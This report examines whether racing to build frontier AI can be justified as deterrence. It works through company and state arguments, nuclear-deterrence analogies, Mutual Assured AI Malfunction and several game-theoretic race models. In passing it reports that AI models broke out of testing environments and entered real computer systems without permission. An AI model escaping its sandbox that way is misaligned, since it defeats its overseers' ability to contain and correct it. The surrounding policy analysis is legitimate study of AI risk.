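# Is Racing to Build Dangerous AI Justified as Deterrence Against Rivals?

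## What is the argument for building dangerous AI before others do?

Some of the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publicly warn that the technology could kill everyone. They usually say they keep building it because less careful rivals would otherwise build it first. Governments reason the same way about rival governments. For decades, nuclear powers gave a similar justification for keeping weapons that could end civilisation, while philosophers, churches and courts asked when that justification was good enough.

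In this report, frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not want and nobody can correct them any longer. Deterrence means keeping others from doing something by making them expect that it will fail or harm them more than it helps them. Racing means building more capable AI sooner than caution alone would justify, to keep up with rivals or stay ahead of them.

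The argument is several years old, but it became a public dispute in 2026. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, each disclosed that summer that its models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without permission. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic with a statement on the social platform X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. It addressed why people who believe AI could kill us all still build it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the stakes. Those at Anthropic have, he wrote, but “they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves”, which is the argument he had come to reject. Two weeks later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer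 of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, took the complaint to the United Nations. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he accused the companies of admitting to catastrophic risks, offering no convincing technical solution, and then justifying themselves by saying they were in a race.

### The argument in numbered steps

Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Advanced AI may be catastrophic.
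2. Someone will build it soon, whatever we do.
3. Who builds it first, and how, changes the size of the risk.
4. We are more careful than whoever would most likely build it in our place.
5. So we may build it, or even must.

Many people with no commercial stake in AI accept that the danger is real. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or of some similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more. People inside the companies give similar numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment, which means getting an AI's aims to match what people want, agreed with Coxon when responding to his resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc,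 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than one in ten chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. These figures are informed people's beliefs rather than measurements, but beliefs are enough for this argument, which is about what a person who holds them may do.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an online essay about the AI debate, lists the common reasons given for the claim that someone will build dangerous AI anyway: capitalism, a lack of regulation, China, and "Moloch", a nickname for competition that leaves all the competitors worse off. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a version of the claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads an Amodei essay from January 2026 as a flat statement that others will go ahead regardless. The argument depends heavily on how soon others could succeed. If nobody else could build superintelligence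 for ten years, a careful company could wait for most of that time. The claim is also partly self-fulfilling, since every developer that cites its rivals' haste gives those rivals a reason to hurry.

Another argument is that the danger depends on who builds the AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that the odds of disaster are fixed. He argues that whether criminals can use a system to make a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well people can understand its inner workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices.

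Some invented numbers show how much force this has. Suppose that a careless developer's superintelligence would carry a 30% chance of catastrophe and a careful developer's 10%, and suppose the world is certain to get one or the other. A careful developer that stays out of it has then tripled the danger, and its clean hands are no use to anyone who dies. This is the argument at its strongest, and it deserves to be taken seriously. Refusing to build is also a choice, and on these numbers it is the deadlier one. (The sum assumes that the careful developer's entry does not itself speed up the careless one or make it more careless. That is a large assumption.)

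A developer that claims to be the most careful in the field may be right and still be far from careful enough. Its rivals make the same claim, and at most one developer can be right. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) observes that each American company believes it must get there before the others because it alone will deploy the technology morally.

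Even someone who accepts all four premises needs a further moral principle to get from "less bad than the alternative" to "permissible", roughly that when a harm is coming anyway, it is acceptable to bring about a milder version of it. Many people accept this principle in small matters, but others hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone else does. The conclusion could also be either that a developer *may* build, which leaves it free to decline, or that it *must* build, in which case the people who resign are the ones who need to justify their choice.

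### A company, a state and an employee

The "we" in that list can be a company, a state or a single employee, and the argument differs a good deal between them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the same division in an October 2026 post called *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness", is his label for a view he opposes. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he attributes three demands to that view: that companies worried about alignment stop, that their employees quit, and that worried countries ban or heavily restrict AI, in each case whether or not anybody else follows.

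A company that makes this argument is talking about other companies. It mostly fears that they will be careless, with weak safeguards and hurried training that could eventually lead to loss of control. Anthropic is the clearest example. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021, and as Huamani notes, it has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the leading developers. But a government can bind all the companies in its territory at once, so a company that says it is helpless should explain what it has done to get such a rule passed. A private agreement among companies would be difficult too. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, points out that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk antitrust liability. He is optimistic about the technical side of managing the pace, but he thinks legal cover and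 political will are missing.

A state's version of the argument is harder to dismiss because there is no government above it. A careless rival state might lose control of its AI, but a competent one might keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei, who describes China as autocratic, second only to the United States in AI capabilities, and running a high-tech surveillance state. He writes that “AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me.” He concedes, with some awkwardness, that AI companies themselves are the next tier of risk. Anthropic likewise argues, in its scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, that democracies and not authoritarian regimes must lead in developing AI. The Trump administration has also been keen to win the race with Chinese companies.

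Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts a much more reluctant form of the state version. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it should resume only if that fails and China's leadership seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland and Amodei both hold that a democracy should, in some circumstances, build superintelligence to keep an autocracy from getting it first. They disagree about whether those circumstances have arrived, which is the main question for an argument that rests on necessity.

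Bengio rejects both the company's case and the state's case because he thinks that no company, and neither country, is prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, the difference between a careful builder and a careless one matters much less. Lowering the risk of disaster from 30% to 10% is a reason to prefer the careful builder, but a choice between 95% and 90% is mainly a reason to find a third option.

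Individual employees face a smaller, more personal decision. Benton describes safety researchers who want to do right by the world but feel trapped, because less conscientious people would take their place if they and their companies stopped, and they risk taking part in enormous harm if they carry on. The claim that someone else would do the work is most believable for individual employees, since a rich company can usually replace them. For the same reason, one more careful employee may change very little, unless they hold a post where individual judgement counts. People who share these fears have made different choices. Hubinger stays at Anthropic. Benton left its safety team in late August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Coxon left the industry altogether, and asked researchers still inside whether they should put their heads down because “it's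 happening anyway”. Bengio also urges safety-minded staff to leave, though he acknowledges real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources the public lacks.

### Amodei's reasons for building

Amodei's two essays of autumn 2026 are the fullest statement of this argument by anyone who runs an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He writes that Anthropic has looked for a middle way.

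He also considers AI's benefits a reason to build it. He began as a biologist and thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. So he would want somebody to build this technology even without competition from China or OpenAI, though presumably more slowly.

The November essay argues that stopping or pausing AI development is “both infeasible and undesirable” because “we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first”, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

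Amodei uses Anthropic's slogan, the “race to the top”, to mean a contest over good conduct. Critics often take it to mean getting to safe AI before somebody else gets to the unsafe kind, which he flatly denies. In his account, Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, X, and shows that a company can follow it and still do well. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of X to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in X. Customers and the press sometimes push companies in the same direction. He says the method still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, but concedes that it works better for one that is, and that being in the lead accelerates the whole field.

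Amodei's critics focus on that concession. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) infers a “revealed strategy” from Anthropic's conduct, in which the company races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pauses to spend its lead on alignment research, and then finishes the job. Amodei is stating his intentions and CA23 is inferring them from behaviour, so neither account refutes the other. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in both of his autumn essays, which he would be unlikely to do if he simply wanted to win. But he could want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down much alone, and a company that must stay near the front to have influence will have to move about as fast as its leading rivals.

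His promise to stop depends on Anthropic coming to believe that safe AI is impossible. Hubinger wrote in September that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Both men can be right, because a company can keep building for years while far from a solution without ever concluding that none exists. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. That pledge was stricter because it required the company to stop after such a failure even if it still believed safe AI was possible.

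### Alexander's Plan A and Plan C

Alexander explains what a careful developer should do with its lead, which Amodei leaves vague. Alexander's Plan A is a global pause in AI development. His Plan C, as Mowshowitz summarises it, covers the ways of proceeding without a pause.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a critic of Plan C, breaks the plan into steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). First, the companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over the rest as much as they can. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they agree among themselves to pause, though by then there may be only one such company left. They then put their full effort into making one AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last possible moment before the careless companies catch up.

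Alexander sees Plan C as a fallback. In his reply to Buterin, reproduced by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most alignment-minded companies second, and he accepts that the companies may fail to arrange even that. But on Mowshowitz's reading, he also thinks that Plan A probably will not happen, and that Plan C is responsible for the good outcome in a large share of the futures where things go well. The two plans compete for the same people. Plan A needs an alarmed public and informed politicians, and resignations like Coxon's may help with both, while Plan C needs the worried researchers to be working at whichever company is ahead when the dangerous moment comes. He therefore opposes telling them to quit. This position has drawn many replies, including Geoffrey Irving's (2026) defence of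 conditional pauses in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*.

On Plan C, the lead is worth having only because the leader will use it to work on safety. The plan therefore depends on the lead being long enough, and on the leader recognising when to stop and then stopping, with rivals close behind and investors watching. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. If that is roughly right, Plan C amounts to years of racing followed by a few weeks of careful work on a problem that Anthropic's own head of alignment science says the company has no plan for solving.

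### Why compare it with nuclear deterrence?

People in this dispute often compare it to the nuclear arms race. Alexander likens halting alone to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Bengio cites the United States' 1946 offer to place the atomic bomb under international control, a plan that failed within a year. The Decoder, a trade news site, called a policy essay by Amodei “Cold War logic in AI clothing”.

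The numbered argument above is very nearly the argument for nuclear deterrence, with frontier AI in place of warheads. A nuclear state admitted that its weapons were terrible and said it would rather nobody had them, but it kept them because giving them up alone seemed to leave the world to someone worse. People who took both the weapons and the enemy seriously have scrutinized that reasoning for decades, and many of them ended up neither endorsing nor condemning deterrence outright.

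Their work yields four tests for anyone who builds dangerous AI to keep others from building it first. The first is about conditions, meaning what must be true for the practice to be tolerable at all and whether the builder meets those terms. The second is a time limit, since a justification that holds in an emergency can expire before the emergency ends. The third is about intentions, and whether a builder may plan, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do. The fourth is about the duty to disarm, and what the builder is doing now, at some sacrifice to itself, to end the race.

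## Is building first a kind of deterrence?

Racing can probably borrow the moral defence of nuclear deterrence only if it deters a rival. Deterrence works by changing what a rival expects, and *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines the two standard ways to do that. Deterrence by punishment threatens further harm, so that the rival would end up worse off even if its act succeeded. Economic sanctions after an invasion are one example, and nuclear retaliation is the extreme one. Deterrence by denial makes the rival expect to fail, for instance by arming the intended victim. Pre-emption, by contrast, means acting first so that the rival never gets the chance, and it doesn't depend on what the rival expects.

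One way to tell deterrence from pre-emption is to ask whether the policy would still work in secret. A threat deters rivals only if they know about it, while a pre-emptive attack works better if they don't see it coming.

By that test, building AI first is mostly pre-emption. A developer that tries to reach superintelligence before its rivals doesn't threaten to punish them for trying. It might hope that a long enough lead will make them give up, which would be deterrence by denial, but the proposed plans don't rely on this. Under Plan C, the careful company releases its AI at the last moment before the careless ones catch up, so a company following the plan expects them to keep racing. The plan would work equally well in secret, except that secrecy could make fundraising harder.

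Racing comes closer to deterrence if a government stays level with a rival so that the rival can't expect to gain by using its AI against anyone. But that deters the rival from using a superintelligence, not from building one, and it leaves the world with two superintelligences where there might have been none.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Building AI first |
|---|---|---|
| What it threatens | Retaliation for an attack | Nothing, except that the rival will come second |
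| What the rival does if it works | Holds back | Tries as hard as it can, and loses |
| What success looks like | The weapons stay in their silos | The winner builds the system and runs it |
| Who bears the risk meanwhile | Everyone, from accidents, false alarms and failed bluffs | Everyone, from the system itself |

The third row matters most for the moral comparison. A submarine captain who retires without ever firing a missile has done the job perfectly, but investors would expect a company that built superintelligence first to switch it on. Racing could therefore kill everyone as soon as it succeeds, while nuclear deterrence kills on a huge scale only if it fails. AI can also be dangerous during development. A warhead in a bunker does nothing by itself, but the AI models that broke into real computer systems in 2026 did so while their makers were still testing them.

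A defender of racing can fairly reply that using AI, unlike using nuclear weapons, would help people by producing the cures Amodei hopes for. That's a real reason to build AI, but it has nothing to do with deterring rivals.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts the difference between the two cases into algebra. His subject is the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of thinking that humans do. Two players each decide whether to act first, and the model has five quantities:

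- *V* is the value of the prize. In the nuclear case it is whatever a country gains by disarming its enemy in a first strike. In the AI case it is the value of a working AGI.
- *I* is the cost of acting.
- *π* is the probability that things go well, so that the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, or the AGI turns out to want what its makers want.
- *D* is the damage each player suffers if things go badly.
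- *S* is the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second.

A country that strikes first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. A country that waits can expect roughly zero, because fear of retaliation holds the other side back too. The smallest prize that would tempt anyone to strike is the one that makes these equal:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

When D goes up, so does V*. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more a country would need to gain from it to justify starting one, which is how the threat of mutual destruction keeps the peace.

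In the AGI race, the player who deploys first can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. The player who comes second can expect SπV − (1 − π)D, because a runaway AI ruins both of them. The damage term is the same in both, so it drops out when one sets them equal:

V* = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This threshold doesn't contain D at all. Making the catastrophe worse gives neither player any reason to hang back.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that acting takes resources worth 1, the damage is 100, the chance of success is 80%, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. In the nuclear case, the prize must be worth at least (1 + 0.2 × 100) / 0.8, or 26.25, before a first strike is tempting. In the AGI race, it need only be worth 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. If the damage is ten times worse, the nuclear threshold rises to 251.25, but the AGI threshold is still 1.25.

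If the damage is again 100 and the prize is worth 20, deploying first has an expected value of 16 − 20 − 1 = −5, and coming second has an expected value of −20. Each player prefers −5 to −20, so they race, even though both would get zero if neither deployed. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes, here from 1.25 to 26.25, that are large enough to make deploying first better than coming second but too small to make it better than neither player deploying. The region gets wider as the damage grows.

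The top of that range is 26.25, the same as the nuclear threshold, because when the winner takes everything, the formula for whether AGI is worth deploying at all is identical to the formula for whether a first strike is worth launching. The two cases differ only in what happens to the player who waits. Tan assumes that a country that doesn't launch a first strike survives, while a player that holds back its AGI soon faces someone else's, with all the same risks. This assumption about AGI is the second premise of the racing argument, that someone will build it soon whatever we do. So the model can't be used as evidence for that premise, though it does show how much follows if we accept it.

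The argument also depends heavily on several other assumptions, including that waiting makes nobody safer. Elsewhere in Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, but he compares going first with coming second at a single moment, when π is the same for both. Suppose instead that one player's restraint lets its rival slow down, raising the rival's chance of success from 80% to 95%. Then the player who waits has an expected payoff of −5, the same as for going first, and any further gain in safety makes waiting the better choice.

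Another assumption is that second place is worth nothing. If the loser got a quarter of the prize, the threshold in the example would double to 2.5, and if the two split it equally, neither would have any reason to race. There is some reason to think second place would be survivable, at least for a nuclear power. In a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume, so if they think second place means annihilation, they will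 race even if they are wrong.

Tan's basic model also assumes that the two players are equally careful. Without that assumption, a player who thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. D therefore affects the decision again, and greater danger now gives the player more reason to hurry. In the example above, a developer that thought itself one percentage point safer than its rival would gain a premium of 1. That covers the whole cost of acting, so the developer would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it. Tan's examples of people who reason this way include Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

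Finally, Tan assumes that the race has already started. He contrasts his results with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts. In that model, if the expected harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first, mutual restraint can be stable, because neither player gains by breaking it. Which model fits depends on the empirical question of whether the United States and China could still stop each other or agree to stop.

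Tan proposes changing the payoffs. Developers could promise to share the winnings. A regulator could also require each developer to put up a large deposit and forfeit it if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit is ordinary deterrence by punishment, aimed at the racing developer. It would have to be twice D to remove the incentive completely. Tan admits that nobody could post that much when D is the ruin of the world, but he thinks smaller deposits would help. He predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, because the players would only learn that D is larger than they had thought.

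### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Deterrence in the strict sense exists in AI policy, but it mostly discourages building first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first.

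Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone writes a doctrine about it. In their view, a country with the only superintelligence might invent weapons that no other country could counter, and might even cancel out other countries' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on its promises. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. Frontier AI is also easy to attack for now, because it needs enormous, hot datacentres that are hard to bury, its supply chains are fragile, and security at most of the companies is lax.

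The doctrine is meant to make states act on that temptation in a more orderly way. They would escalate in steps, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on datacentres, and finally wider hostilities. They would tell each other which activities would provoke a response, chiefly an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They would put datacentres far from cities, so that an attack needn't kill civilians, and would gradually let inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would last for some years, until states could reach an agreement they can verify.

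They acknowledge that MAIM's resemblance to MAD is limited. MAD depends on retaliation, while MAIM "represents AI preemption", which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Racing also involves pre-emption, but a racing state tries to build dangerous AI before its rivals do, while a state following MAIM sabotages a rival's project. MAIM also deters, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make the sabotage unnecessary, and it passes the submarine captain's test. Under MAIM the racer is the aggressor, which matters for any defence of racing as deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja even say that states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war.

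*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), makes the sharpest objection to MAIM: a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and gets sabotaged, so it may as well ignore it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, would have reason to avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions by pressing on. A simpler answer is that MAIM lets states keep ordinary AI, so a state that crosses the red line risks losing datacentres it could otherwise have kept. This gives states a reason to comply only if the line is clear and the attackers are precise.

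Deterrence is unreliable if rivals can't accurately judge each other's AI progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it relied heavily on clever design and needed comparatively little hardware. Spies who count chips could miss a breakthrough like that. They could also see China buying chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. And if each side expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack sooner.

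MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a project, because developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's AI projects, but both projects continue more slowly. To deter a state that thinks world dominance is at stake, the attackers would have to threaten much more than its datacentres. MAIM would then rely on threatening punishment rather than preventing success, which is more dangerous. MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in huge datacentres. Those activities are easier to monitor, but drawing the line there amounts to deterring advanced AI altogether.

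Wildeford is also sceptical. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, he and Oscar Delaney question whether any country could get a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI systems doing research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. If they're wrong, though, both MAIM and racing lose much of their purpose.

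Other writers at RAND would rather limit the harm a winner could do to everyone else. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that steadied the Cold War rivalry. They want to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the United States more resilient, and they warn against an all-out race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. In terms of Tan's model, resilience increases what the player in second place keeps, which weakens the reason to race. This is deterrence by denial, and a country can practise it without building superintelligence first or bombing a rival that does.

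### Could faster development steady relations between states?

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a case for speed. She argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far along anybody else is. Her case doesn't depend on making threats or winning the race. It builds on Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, and its neighbours arm in turn because they can't tell defence from preparation for attack. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's abilities and intentions, and they went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps argues that the longer the equivalent period lasts for AI, the more chances there are for a fatal misreading.

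She also thinks leaders could use AGI to forecast the effects of a blockade or sanctions and how the other side would interpret them. If rival governments ran similar simulations and got similar answers, they would surprise each other less.

The argument is interesting, but it doesn't do much to justify racing. Kreps wants development to be both quick and visible, with states publishing enough test results and information about computing power for rivals to follow each other's progress. She concedes that this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may lose out. Racing makes that problem worse, since people who think coming second would be fatal don't usually publish their progress. Her argument is also mainly about war between states. She discusses AI errors that could set off an escalation, but not an AI that escapes control, and it isn't obvious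 how a faster race would prevent that.

The case for building first also depends on how far away AGI is. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a very long murky period to shorten. Miles Brundage, who argues the opposite case in the same collection, expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he's even roughly right, little of that period is left to shorten. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if others did.

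### Giving up the bomb, or arming a second militia?

Alexander's comparison between halting alone and disarming alone is one of four in his reply to Buterin, which Pace quotes at length. The other three are closer to everyday politics. He supports the Democrats as the lesser evil in a vicious political system. Although he considers war evil, he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it to avoid leaving it to bad people. He thinks that in each case a decent person can hate the contest and still be right not to concede it.

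The nuclear comparison is right on its central point, that unilateral restraint can leave the least restrained party in control, and that someone who sincerely wants mutual disarmament can refuse to go first without being a hypocrite. But a company that halts is more like a country deciding not to build its first bomb than one giving up weapons that already protect it. A halt is also easier to reverse than dismantling an arsenal. Irving proposes that a company stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, and start training again if nobody follows. And if Anthropic stopped, the United States would still have OpenAI and Google, so it would be far from disarmed.

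Pace prefers other comparisons. In one, the reader is the government of Mexico. Some drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the state, and a group of citizens responds by arming itself to overthrow the state first, planning to then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. The government stops the cartels and must decide whether to reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. In another, firing more than a hundred nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. Badistan is secretly building enough of them to blackmail Goodistan out of power, and Thirdistan races to do so sooner, so that it can take power and then deal with Badistan. Goodistan stops Badistan and must decide what to do about Thirdistan.

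In Pace's stories, the well-meaning group is seeking power over everybody rather than a defence against rivals. It does so by means that endanger everybody, and the people it endangers have no particular reason to trust its plans for afterwards. Alexander's nuclear comparison leaves this out. Vitalik Buterin had made a similar complaint, that Plan C and an openly jingoistic race for dominance "amount to basically the exact same thing". That goes a bit far, since what a company does with its lead matters a great deal. But a bystander who has to judge the two before either has won will see much the same behaviour.

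Still, Pace makes his case easier by assuming that somebody has already stopped the cartels. The second militia then has no excuse, so of course the government should arrest it. Alexander is worried about the case where nobody stops the cartels. If the government had collapsed and the cartels were a week from the capital, a lot of people would join that militia, and it isn't obvious that they'd be wrong.

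Which comparison fits better depends on who is racing. A company in a country with a working government resembles a militia in Pace's Mexico, and its first duty is to help that government stop all the militias. Alexander's comparison is closer for a government facing a foreign rival, although even that government would be building its first bomb rather than keeping one it already had.

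## Does a careful competitor lower the total risk?

Racing could be justified even if it deters nobody. If a careful developer makes catastrophe less likely by joining the race, that's a good reason to join. But if we compare a careless developer's 30% risk of catastrophe with a careful developer's 10%, we assume that the careless one won't react to a new competitor, and companies usually react to new competitors.

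A slightly longer sum drops the assumption. It has four probabilities:

- *b*₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the careful developer stays out.
- *a* is the chance of catastrophe if it enters and wins.
- *b*₁ is the chance of catastrophe if it enters and a rival wins anyway.
- *q* is its chance of winning.

Entry lowers the total risk only if

qa + (1 − q)b₁ < b₀

Suppose that *b*₀ is 20%, *a* is 10% and *q* is 40%. If the rivals carry on as before, *b*₁ is also 20% and the total is 16%, so the careful company has lowered the risk by four percentage points. But its arrival might make the rivals test less and release sooner. If that raises *b*₁ above about 26.7%, the total exceeds 20% and the company has made things worse, even if it is sincere and its own risk is less than half its rivals'.

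These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The useful part is how the break-even point moves with the company's chance of winning:

| Chance that the careful developer wins | Rivals' risk at which entry starts to backfire |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21.1% |
| 25% | 23.3% |
| 40% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 35% |

A company with a small chance of winning can make its rivals only slightly more dangerous before it raises the total risk, because it is certain to put pressure on them but helps only if it beats them, which is unlikely. Hurrying also makes the careful company less careful. If the race raises *a* from 10% to 15%, the 26.7% limit falls to 23.3%.

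Entry can also change the chance that everybody agrees to slow down. Suppose that chance is 30% if the careful developer stays out, and that an agreement would cut the risk to 5%. The total risk if it stays out is then 15.5%. Suppose also that entry raises the rivals' risk only modestly, to 23%, so the risk without an agreement is 17.8%, compared with 20% if the developer stays out. Entry still does net harm if it cuts the chance of an agreement below about 18%, which it might do by adding investors who would lose money from a pause. But a company at the frontier that asks for rules is harder to dismiss than an outsider, and if entry raises the chance of an agreement to 40%, the total risk falls to 12.7%.

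### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the idea that competitors make each other less safe its standard mathematical form. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI, which will transform the world. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins safely, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

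When two teams know each other's capability, the leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the runner-up to cut corners and overtake. If the leader's safety is *s* and its lead in capability is Δ, the runner-up can win by dropping its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore holds back only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader picks *s* = Δ/*e*.

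With a lead of 0.3 and bitter enemies (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. These percentages are far too high to take literally, because in this model a team that skips all precautions is certain to cause a disaster. But the model does show that the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger and fewer when enmity is greater.

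Adding teams shrinks the leader's average lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the second best is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Among bitter enemies who know each other's capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. The new teams raise the risk even if they never win, because they narrow the winner's lead. Armstrong and his co-authors note that the effect is worst when taking risks matters more than skill, since big differences in skill keep the leader well ahead.

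"Racing to the Precipice" reports, as a surprising result, that information also makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know little about each other's capability, or their own, can't tell when they are neck and neck.

The model's teams all have the same preferences and differ only in skill, so none of them represents the careful company. Even so, the model suggests that *q* and *b*₁ are connected. A careful company that is far behind puts no pressure on its rivals, but it won't win either. One that draws level has a real chance of winning but also puts the most pressure on its rivals. The best position is far in front, and a company has to race very hard to get there.

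### What later models changed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that rivals may relax if they learn they are far apart, or start cutting corners if they learn they are close. So openness could be a hazard when two companies really are level, but it isn't always one. The paper also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning.

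In the 2013 model, each team makes a single choice. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), instead models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. Each firm continues as long as another step would raise its profits by a greater proportion than the step's risk of disaster. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, no earlier than a monopolist would have stopped and possibly later. If they find out slowly, they can end up in a race that neither ever leaves, which makes disaster certain.

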